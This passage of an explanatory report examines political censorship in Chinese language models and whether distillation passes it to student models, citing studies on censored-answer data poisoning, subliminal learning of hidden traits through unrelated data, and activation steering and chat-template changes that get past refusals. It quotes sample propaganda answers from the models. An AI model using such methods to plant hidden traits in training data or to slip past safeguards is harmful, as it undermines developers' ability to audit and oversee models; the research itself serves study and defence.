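A language model can't look up how it was trained, so the list isn't reliable evidence of Alibaba's training rules. Colville told the model in the opening that such rules existed, and it may have written a plausible set. The favourable answer is also weak evidence by itself, since the model had just written an instruction to be favourable. The comparison between countries is better evidence. The same opening produced a demand for positivity only for China, so the model does associate China with a different kind of answer. It might have learned this from Alibaba's post-training or from the large amount of official Chinese text online.

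The group's longer report, *Guided Intelligence* by Colville, Yang and colleagues, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a larger Qwen3 model from 2025 without using this technique. Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, but it followed the party's position on human rights in Tibet and played down criticism elsewhere. Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, often in the language of official statements. In English it aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang, while in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

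Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence operations, funded the report. The report is also qualitative. The researchers asked each question about three times and judged the answers themselves. It shows that slant exists and can be stronger in English than in other languages, but it can't measure how common the slant is.

The report also describes a case where the weights were more restrictive than the company's own service. When the researchers tested Kimi K2 Thinking without internet access on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, it followed official positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version on Kimi's international website could search the web, and it used foreign sources to give balanced answers to some of the same questions. On others, it began to use such sources before a filter stopped it. Web search apparently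 offset some of the slant in the weights, so a developer who tried the website before downloading the model could underestimate that slant.

### Models in 2026

The broadest measurements from 2026 concern questions about countries other than China. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, reports in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) that in April it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions, ranging from cuisine to human rights, about each of 37 places. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China had displaced material about the country in question. A score of 2 meant that material about China had replaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant that the answer barely mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

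Kimi K2.5's answer about how Australia views the international order is typical of the problem. After one sentence on Australia, the model moved on to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. Answers about food, geography and most economic subjects were normal. For the ten topics with the most displacement, CEIAS reports the following shares of answers scoring 2 or 3, along with the failure rate on all 40 questions about Taiwan:

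| Model | Ten topics, in English | Ten topics, in Mandarin | Questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |

Qwen's 14% comes mostly from a single topic. In English, it failed 86% of the time when asked about a country's policy on Taiwan, so it failed only about 6% of the time on the other nine topics. It was also strict about Taiwan itself. When asked about Taiwanese cuisine, it began by stating that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

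These results show what a customer might receive, but they don't isolate the effect of the models' weights, because CEIAS used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies. Some of those companies may add their own instructions or run altered versions of a model. CEIAS also asked each question only once in each language. Its test ignored factual errors and omissions as long as the answer was about the right country, so it would miss much of the slant that the China Media Project looked for.

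Estonia's foreign intelligence service found the same behavior in DeepSeek. When asked about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, the model acknowledged international concern only vaguely and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. If a developer used such a model to write training text about European politics, removing every question that mentions China would not remove the official Chinese positions.

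The large effect of language in the table may not come from censorship training alone, because American models show a similar effect. In the study by Waight and colleagues, evaluators rated Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one 68.8% of the time, Fortune (2026) reports. Chinese-language training text probably explains some of the gap for Kimi and GLM too, but it can't easily explain why Qwen, which also learned from a great deal of Chinese text, shows no gap. Switching to another language doesn't always reduce censorship either. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes testing three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts, and the results in English, French and Japanese were almost the same as those in Mandarin. Those chatbots may have had filters that work in every language.

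There is little evidence about the newest models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 but published results only on capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a downloaded copy of the model, which would have been ideal for measuring political censorship, but it covered only capability, security and safeguards. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* rates DeepSeek V4 Flash "poor", but the certificate is preliminary and has no valid score, either overall or for historical revisionism. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an anecdote from July 2026, in which researchers got a response from one of DeepSeek's open models saying that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps.

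Censorship has clearly persisted since R1, but it hasn't grown steadily. At DeepSeek, it rose sharply from V3 to R1. CAISI ranked R1-0528 as more censored than every other Chinese model it had tested, including the later V3.1, so DeepSeek's censorship seems to have eased somewhat during 2025. According to the China Media Project's evidence, Qwen became stricter between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. None of these tests used the same questions for the 2025 and 2026 models, so the 2026 figures can't be used to extend either trend.

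Censorship still often takes the form it did in R1, which nearly always gave an official statement in place of an answer. About 68% of the answers that CEIAS flagged were complete diversions of the same kind. The censorship of questions about other countries' politics may not be new, since earlier studies mostly asked about China. The clearest difference is that R1 censored sensitive questions about China heavily in both English and Chinese, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 were far more restrictive in Chinese. A developer who checks such a model only in English could miss most of the censorship it would introduce into a Chinese-language training set.

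## Do students trained on a censoring teacher's answers become censors?

DeepSeek unintentionally created a large test of this question when it used about 800,000 samples to distill R1 into six smaller models. The six started as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama models and have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. If students pick up a teacher's norms along with its skills, these models should censor much as R1 does.

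Naseh and colleagues gave all six students the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. The students each censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or roughly 15 to 30 prompts. Most of the prompts they censored were about the Tiananmen killings.

Even these few answers usually differed from R1's, because the student had written something in its reasoning trace first. When asked how questions about Tiananmen Square were affecting "our virtual citizen credits", the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its trace and then refused to answer. The researchers think it plausible that some censored answers got into the 800,000 samples, but they leave the question open.

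*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty, cites this study for a stronger claim, that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it. The researchers found this transfer when they deliberately added censored answers to a student's training data, but they did not find it in the students DeepSeek released.

### A test with the opposite result

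Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three of the same students, all based on Qwen. They used 513 harmful requests, 500 ordinary ones and 1,455 political prompts from two collections of material likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I cannot", and separately counted how often the student left its reasoning trace empty. The last column of the table gives Naseh and colleagues' results for the same three models.

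| Student | Refused harmful prompts | Refused political prompts | Empty trace, harmful prompts | Empty trace, political prompts | Censored on the R1 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 6.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 7B | 23.0% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% | 0.29% |
| Qwen 32B | 25.7% | 43.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% | 0.30% |

All three students refused political prompts more often than harmful ones. They refused at most 2% of ordinary requests and left the trace empty on at most 3%, so the counting method alone can't explain the political result.

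Nearly every political refusal followed an empty trace, as in R1. But the students also left the trace empty on another 33% to 44% of the political prompts that they did answer, often with the official position. When Cyberey and Evans asked the 7B student how to propose direct elections in China, it praised the existing electoral system. The 32B student, asked about the consequences of an invasion of Taiwan, denied that there was any "Taiwan issue".

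As with R1, the form of censorship depended on the subject. Prompts about Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests led to refusals at least 90% of the time, while prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty and Tibetan independence mostly led to an answer with no reasoning. The 7B student declined a question about early COVID-19 cases with the same two sentences that R1 had used to decline one about Tiananmen Square.

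### What happens inside the 7B student

Cyberey and Evans also looked for the point at which the 7B student decides whether to reason. Just after the trace opens, a single line break leads into normal reasoning, and a double line break ends the trace at once. They scored each prompt by the difference between the two probabilities:

$$s = p(\text{double break}) - p(\text{single break})$$

A score of 1 means that the student is certain to skip its reasoning, and −1 means that it is certain to reason.

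They then compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) for prompts with high and low scores. The average difference between the two groups defines a direction in the space of activations. Other prompts' positions along this direction closely matched their scores. On average, political prompts lay furthest towards skipping, followed by harmful prompts and then ordinary ones.

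Something else could cause this correlation, so the researchers also shifted the activations along the direction. Shifting them one way made the student more likely to reason, and shifting them the other way made it less likely. The direction therefore has some causal influence on this.

When the student did reason, it could explain why Tiananmen is taboo in China and mentioned government censorship, so it had kept the facts that it normally declined to give. However, a shifted model's answers aren't necessarily its "real" opinions. On Taiwan's independence, a moderate shift led the student to acknowledge that the issue was complex, and a larger shift led it to recognise Taiwan as an independent nation.

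A student can also skip its reasoning without refusing. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied the 70B student, which DeepSeek made from Llama. In a balanced sample of 300 answers, 96% of refusals had an empty reasoning trace, but 40% of the answers with an empty trace weren't refusals. Some of these were short replies to harmless questions. When the researchers forced the student to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. An empty trace seems to make a refusal more likely, but the subject of the question matters much more.

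### Why the results conflict

For the 32B student, Naseh and colleagues found censorship on 0.3% of prompts, while Cyberey and Evans found refusals on 44%. Differences between the two sets of prompts may explain part of the gap. Cyberey and Evans's prompts probably overlap with the party-related collection that Naseh and colleagues rejected because o3-mini-high also censored most of it. Some of the refusals Cyberey and Evans counted could therefore reflect ordinary caution about harmful requests.

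But the students left the trace empty on only 2% to 5% of plainly harmful prompts, so harmfulness can't explain why they did so on 60% to 75% of the political ones.

The style of the prompts doesn't explain much either. The social media posts that make up most of the R1 prompts were longer on average than GPT-4o's questions, and the students might censor short, direct questions but answer rambling ones. However, if the 32B student had censored 44% of GPT-4o's roughly 1,033 questions and nothing else, Naseh and colleagues would have found about 450 censored answers instead of 30.

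The two teams also measured censorship differently. The 60% to 75% figures overstate censorship because an empty trace can precede a harmless answer. But Naseh and colleagues counted both refusals and template answers, which should have given a higher figure than counting refusals alone.

The most likely explanation is the chat template, the fixed text that software places around a user's question. DeepSeek recommends a template that makes the student reason by starting its output with the opening of a reasoning trace and a line break. Cyberey and Evans left out the line break, so their students could skip the reasoning. Naseh and colleagues don't report their template, but they followed DeepSeek's advice on sampling temperature. If they also used the recommended template, their students had to start reasoning on every prompt.

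In that case, Cyberey and Evans's own results suggest that few refusals would remain. The three students refused after some reasoning on only 0.1%, 1.0% and 2.0% of all political prompts. A forced start would also explain the odd trace in which a student introduced itself before refusing, since it had to write something. Similarly, when Naseh and colleagues got R1 to start reasoning, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored.

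The template probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When the 32B student did reason about a political prompt, it still refused about 8% of the time, far more often than on the R1 prompts. Harmful requests in the collection might explain the rest. Neither team ran both sets of prompts with both templates, which would settle the question. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (November 2025) still listed the effect of distillation on refusals as a question for future work.

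Both studies could also have missed slanted answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning traces with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics and found more of the relevant keywords in the trace than in the answer for nearly all of them. Traces are often longer than answers, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a student that had learned to discuss a fact in its trace but omit it from its answer could have passed both tests.

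### Did the students get the norms from DeepSeek?

The three students in Cyberey and Evans's study started as Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which may have trained some of the censorship into them before DeepSeek trained them further. Cyberey and Evans didn't test the original Qwen models on the political prompts. One of their two prompt collections also contains prompts chosen because an earlier Qwen model refused them.

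Some evidence suggests that Qwen models treat these subjects differently even without R1's influence. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a second model to reproduce Qwen2.5-7B's activations on ordinary prompts. They then ranked 518 groups of new prompts by how much the two models still differed. The groups related to political censorship ranked well above chance, scoring 0.54 against 0.16 for a random order (a perfect ranking scores 1). A second measure of the difference gave only 0.30. An unusual internal reaction to these subjects could make refusal easier to teach, though it is not itself a refusal.

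*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reports an internal feature linked to "Chinese government alignment" in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Alibaba's Qwen3. The study measured the feature's effect on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Hong Kong's democracy and press freedom. Since Qwen3 has such a feature, finding one in a student based on Qwen wouldn't show that the student got it from R1.

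The Llama student is a better test because Meta had no reason to train its model to follow Beijing's norms. Rager and colleagues compared the 70B student with Llama-3.3-70B, the model it started from. The student refused requests in every category of subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, while Llama answered requests in all of them. Both models refused many of the same requests about crime and violence, so the student hadn't become more cautious about everything.

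This is good evidence that DeepSeek's training put the norms into the student. DeepSeek hasn't published the samples, so outsiders can't count the censored answers in them or train a comparison student without the political ones.

Naseh and colleagues tested the same Llama student and found that it censored only 0.15% of their prompts. So the studies conflict on Llama as well as Qwen, and Alibaba's training can't be the main reason.

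### The students' safety by Chinese criteria

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, make a different kind of before-and-after comparison. The researchers, who work for the Chinese telecoms company China Unicom, tested all six students and, for each one, an earlier model from the same family. They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language test with five areas and 31 categories that correspond to the risks in China's official standards.

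The area closest to political censorship is "violation of values". For its risky questions, the researchers measured how often a model refused and how often it gave what they call a responsible answer, which includes positive guidance:

| Model family and size | Refused, before | Refused, after | Responsible, before | Responsible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 79% | 83% | 68% | 69% |
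| Qwen 7B | 87% | 88% | 86% | 73% |
| Qwen 14B | 90% | 85% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen 32B | 88% | 89% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama 8B | 84% | 88% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 70B | 72% | 81% | 69% | 79% |

Both Llama models moved towards the Chinese criteria on both measures, but the Qwen results are mixed. The percentages imply a set of about 266 questions, so the small rises in refusals for the 7B and 32B models amount to one question each.

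The models also became more alike. Their rates of responsible answers ranged from 60% to 89% before distillation and from 69% to 79% afterwards. This may be because training on the same 800,000 samples moved all six models towards one style of answer.

The researchers suggest a less political explanation for Llama. Its original training included little Chinese, so the samples may have taught it to understand Chinese questions about safety. "Violation of values" also covers terrorism and pornography, so a rise in refusals needn't be about politics. The 8B comparison also isn't a true before-and-after test, because Zhang and colleagues compared the student with Meta's instruction-tuned model, whereas Rager and colleagues describe the student as a fine-tuned version of the base model.

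Overall, the study found that distillation made the models slightly less safe by Chinese standards. Average accuracy at identifying risky content fell from 76.2% to 74.0%, and all six students refused fewer questions involving discrimination. So distillation didn't transfer all of the official norms.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 safety instructions and reasoning examples. The average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, while scores for mathematics, science and programming changed little. The team also published these stricter models, so a developer who wants a student of R1 can download one trained further to follow the Chinese criteria.

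### Adding censored answers on purpose

None of these comparisons controls the student's training data. Naseh and colleagues controlled it in a small experiment about Taiwan. They took 1,000 samples that other researchers had compiled for distilling reasoning and added up to 30 Taiwan prompts with censored answers. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on each version of the data for five epochs. They then tested the resulting models on 200 other Taiwan prompts, using GPT-4.1 to judge which answers were censored.

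With 30 added samples, the student censored 191 of the 200 prompts, or 95.5%. With 10 samples, the result depended on which ones they chose:

- 82% with randomly chosen template answers
- 84.5% with prompts picked to cover different aspects of Taiwan
- 98.5% when every answer was the same refusal sentence

The random and varied samples differ by only five prompts out of 200, which could be chance. The uniform refusals were clearly more effective, probably because one fixed sentence is easier to learn than ten different speeches. Developers who collect a teacher's answers should therefore be especially careful to remove repeated refusals, including the stock apologies that a chat service's filter inserts.

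The student's test scores gave little sign of the change. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 41.9% without any added samples and between 41.9% and 46.0% with them. Its scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, went up in some runs and down in others. On MATH-500, a larger set of mathematics problems, its score dropped from 84.6% to between 80.0% and 82.8%. The censored samples may have caused this small drop, but the scores didn't keep falling as the researchers added more. A developer who checked only these benchmarks could release the student without noticing that it now gave official statements about Taiwan.

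The experiment shows that a student can learn a norm from a teacher's answers and apply it to new questions. However, the training and test prompts all came from the set that R1 censors, so the new questions may have closely resembled the old ones. The starting model was also Chinese. It can't have caused the steady rise in censorship as the researchers added samples, because it was the same each time, but a model that already knew the official position on Taiwan might need fewer examples than Llama would.

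### Spillover to other subjects

Naseh and colleagues added samples only about Taiwan, but they also tested the students on 200 prompts from ten other politically sensitive categories. Censorship in those categories also rose as they added more Taiwan samples, though less than it did on Taiwan. The students had apparently learned to connect Taiwan with other subjects Beijing considers sensitive, or the fine-tuning had strengthened a connection already present in Qwen.

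As the researchers added more Taiwan samples, the student also answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing a reasoning trace more often. This side effect didn't necessarily make the answers wrong, but the developer had been trying to teach the student to reason.

Both effects may come from the way R1 censors. Each added sample paired an official statement with an empty reasoning trace, so the student could learn the two behaviors separately. It might give official statements only on political questions but leave the trace empty on many other questions too. Adding censored answers with full reasoning traces would test this explanation.

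DeepSeek's released students show a similar spread. When Cyberey and Evans asked the 7B student how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, a question that doesn't mention China, it replied that "in China, we adhere to the core socialist values". The 32B student replied similarly when asked how to use propaganda against someone.

A political slant can also spread from one subject to others without any censorship. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 academic, factually defensible answers that took a right-wing view of economics. The model's answers then shifted on unrelated subjects, such as race and environmental regulation. Mixing in general training data didn't remove the effect. This suggests that developers can't assume a slant on one subject will stay confined to it, though the study isn't about state norms.

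### How many censored answers does it take?

In the Taiwan experiment, 10 samples out of 1,010 were about 1% of the training data. The same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be about 8,000. If the effect depends on the share of censored answers, DeepSeek's students would have needed thousands of them to become as censored about Taiwan as the student in the experiment. If it depends on the number, ten could have been enough, and a large dataset could include that many by accident.

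The experiment doesn't show whether a student's censorship depends on the number of censored answers in its training data or on their share of it. Every dataset started with the same 1,000 reasoning samples, so the two rose together. Adding the same ten censored answers to datasets of 10,000 and 100,000 samples would separate them. Until someone runs that test, a developer who filters R1's answers can't tell whether 100 missed template answers in a set of 800,000 are harmless or more than enough to produce a censoring student.

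## Can the norms pass through data that never mentions politics?

A developer could prevent what happened in the Taiwan experiment by removing every political answer from the teacher's output and keeping only the algebra. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this filtering may not always be enough. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait.

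### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in July 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises their design:

1. The researchers give a teacher some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as to continue a sequence of numbers.
3. The student goes through fine-tuning on those answers.
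4. The researchers ask the student about subjects related to the trait.

Cloud and colleagues also filtered the answers to remove any reference to the trait. A student model trained only on numbers from a teacher with a preference for owls still developed the same preference.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment with Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million weights. They trained control students on numbers from the unmodified model, so any difference had to come from the teacher's preference. When teacher and student started as the same pre-trained model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Among those students, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points.

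Part of the signal was how often the teacher wrote each number. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in 10,000 answers, then built sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. OLMo-1B, a larger open model, acquired only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers probably matters more in that model. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

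The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students were trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the paraphrased texts had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted the preference. A filter that checks the meaning of each sentence would not remove such data.

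### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some trait, which changes its weights by $\Delta_T$. The student then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on inputs $x$ of any kind, without ever training on the trait itself.

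Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how each output on $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. If the student reduces the squared difference with a small step of size $\eta$, its own weights change by

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T.$$

The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

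$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J(x)\Delta_T \rVert^2\big] \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The squared length is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for those inputs. If it is positive, a small enough step also makes the student better at whatever the teacher was training on.

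The argument depends on both models having the same $J(x)$. If the student starts from different weights, the product is no longer a square and could be negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for a single training example and relies on the same condition. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the example of a student that learned to recognise handwritten digits by matching some of a teacher's outputs on random noise.

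The theorem assumes one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee the same alignment later in training. Its experiment, also on handwritten digits, suggests that the alignment lasts and contributes to the transfer. The theorem also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs. Sampled text is a noisier signal, and filtering distorts it further.

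The argument has a further gap for state norms. A company's post-training teaches a model mathematics, manners and official positions together, and $\Delta_T$ is the sum of these changes. The theorem shows only that the student moves towards this sum, not that it moves towards each part. A student could move towards its teacher mainly by getting better at mathematics, while its handling of Taiwan stayed the same or moved the other way.

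### Transfer between different models

The theorem doesn't cover most developers who train an American model on DeepSeek's answers, because the two models don't share starting weights. For a while, researchers thought subliminal learning might be impossible in such cases. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student needs internal structures similar to the teacher's to connect a pattern in the data to the trait, and concludes that the two must share starting weights.

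Tang and colleagues found that this condition is too strict. They compared models that shared their initial random weights, their pre-training data, both or neither. Each increase in the table is the median among students that exceeded every control.

| Teacher and student | Pythia students above every control | Increase, in points | OLMo students above every control | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
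| Same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same random starting weights, different pre-training | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different random starting weights, same pre-training data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

("Different pre-training" means a different order of the same text for Pythia and a different body of text for OLMo.)

Transfer occurred in every row, but it was by far strongest when teacher and student were the same pre-trained model. Among the OLMo models, sharing only the random starting weights gave no advantage over sharing only the data. So the main thing for a developer to check is whether both models come from the same pre-trained model.

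The results changed when the student continued an ordinary piece of text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage.

A teacher can give the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places even if the text never mentions a bear, and the student learns to do the same. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison between the teacher's and student's probabilities, transfer fell sharply, and it nearly disappeared between Pythia-160M and a larger Pythia model. A censoring teacher could likewise give extra probability to "province" after "Taiwan" in an article about chip exports, even if the article's next word is different. Nobody seems to have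 tested whether this happens, but if it does, a developer who filters only the text would miss it.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) also found that a student learns more from a teacher's probabilities than from its text. It tested whether a Qwen3.6 student could pick up a teacher's learned skill, which required answering with four numbers, by training on unrelated data. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities had an average error of 3.73, compared with the teacher's 1.05. A student trained on the teacher's sampled words learned the format of the answers, but its error was 5.88, worse than always guessing the average. Anyone can obtain full probabilities from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models because the companies publish the weights, whereas developers often get only text from a closed model.

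Some traits do pass between unrelated models through text alone. A LessWrong post, *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, reports that the open model OLMo-3-32B identified itself as GPT 70.5% of the time after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 45.5% after the same training on answers written by people. The effect was stronger in models with more recent training data, possibly because that data contains enough GPT-written text from the web for the models to associate its style with the name GPT. A student pre-trained on enough of DeepSeek's answers could conceivably associate their style with DeepSeek's politics too.

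These results make subliminal learning a less likely explanation for the censorship that Rager and colleagues found in the Llama student. DeepSeek trained that student on text from R1, which started from different weights. Censored answers among the 800,000 training samples would explain the censorship more easily.

### How much of a changed refusal habit gets through

A preference for owls is very different from a rule about which questions to refuse. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, but they looked at harmful requests rather than political ones.

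The researchers used two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each, they compared the activations for 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal. They then made a teacher by shifting the model's activations away from refusal, at several strengths. The teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student from the same model family learned from the answers. A control student learned from the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts.

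GPT-4.1 then judged how often each model gave an unsafe answer to 100 harmful requests. The researchers divided the student's increase by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's unsafe rate} - \text{control student's unsafe rate}}{\text{altered teacher's unsafe rate} - \text{unaltered teacher's unsafe rate}}$$

A value of 0 means none of the change reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table leaves out the weakest shift because the teachers changed too little to give a reliable ratio.

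| Strength of shift | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama $\tau$ | Qwen $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | | |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed almost as safe as its control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. The Qwen student showed no such threshold, taking on about a third of the teacher's change even at a moderate strength and well over half at the highest.

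This is the closest evidence on whether a refusal habit can pass through harmless data within a model family, and it suggests that Qwen may be especially receptive. But Konig and colleagues made their teachers refuse less, while a censoring teacher refuses more. Losing a habit may be easier than gaining one, particularly since the control students also became slightly less safe. The researchers also didn't test shifting the teacher in a random direction, so some of the effect could come from any disturbance to the model. The altered teachers may also have given fewer warnings when answering harmless questions, in which case the students could have learned the change from visible differences in the answers.

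### A Chinese teacher and an American student

The San Francisco company CTGT directly tested whether political norms pass through data that never mentions politics. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights because some hosting companies had added their own moderation.

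The LineageEval test measures censorship with 152 pairs of questions, each with one sensitive question about China and one on a similar subject elsewhere. For example, it pairs Tiananmen with the Gwangju massacre in South Korea, Taiwan with Kosovo, and a freeze on bank deposits in Henan with one in Cyprus. Half of the pairs are political and half are about economic events with political weight. A model that avoids every painful subject would do equally badly on both questions in a pair, so the difference between the two scores isolates special treatment of China.

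When the researchers asked DeepSeek what caused the famine during the Great Leap Forward, it cited bad weather and poor management, declined to give a death toll and praised the government's later work on food security. Asked about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, it named Stalin, mentioned forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. The student model trained on DeepSeek's financial answers described the Chinese famine frankly, including the People's Communes and the inflated grain quotas.

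Four models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored every answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. cgorlla's Hacker News post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* reports that their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (r = 0.948). A high correlation is easier to get when the answers range from flat refusals to full histories, so it doesn't prove that the models can detect a slight slant.

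These are the average scores on the 76 political pairs:

| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Average gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

DeepSeek's gap was 32.02 points over all 152 pairs, which implies a gap of about 19 points on the economic pairs. The three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, including DeepSeek's student, had overall gaps of between 2.58 and 3.94 points. Since their political gaps were close to zero, even the unmodified American model must have scored several points worse on the Chinese side of the economic pairs. Those pairs may be less well matched than the political ones.

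CTGT said on Hacker News that every student stayed within one point of its starting model, but in the company's own table the student taught by DeepSeek moved 1.8 points, toward less censorship. A smaller 20B model trained only on its own answers moved 6.9 points, and fewer than half of its pairs gave valid scores. A change that large without any Chinese teacher suggests that the measure is quite noisy. It could easily miss a small transfer, though not one that brought a student anywhere near DeepSeek's level of censorship.

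CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells distilled models to regulated industries, where Semafor reports that fear of inherited censorship has made companies hesitant about models with Chinese origins. CTGT told Semafor that the models it sells don't use Chinese ones. It has published the questions, scoring rules and code, so other researchers can check the result.

### Was the result self-evident?

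Several readers on Hacker News thought the study's result was predictable. One compared the study to training a model on text about forestry and then finding no political censorship in it. The financial training data contained nothing sensitive about China, and the teacher and student didn't share starting weights, so both common sense and the research on subliminal learning gave reason to expect that the student wouldn't pick up political censorship.

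In reply, cgorlla agreed that CTGT had expected this outcome, but argued that the public debate needed data from a realistic task. Another participant, siddarthpm, added that leaving China out of the training data was the point of the experiment. If the data had included political answers, the student could have learned censorship by imitation, and the test would not have shown whether hidden transfer occurred.

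This is a fair defence of the design. Many companies want a teacher for one narrow task, and it is useful for them to know that a heavily censoring teacher passed on no detectable censorship. But the study's title on Hacker News, which says that distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS "doesn't transfer censorship", is much broader than one finance experiment can support. Naseh and colleagues got the opposite result with ten censored answers in the data.

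Another weakness is the small amount of training data. A critic quoted a passage from CTGT's write-up that lists 220 training prompts, 176 examples based on the student's own attempts and 181 completions kept for fine-tuning. A small dataset doesn't rule out subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts, though their students learned from token probabilities.

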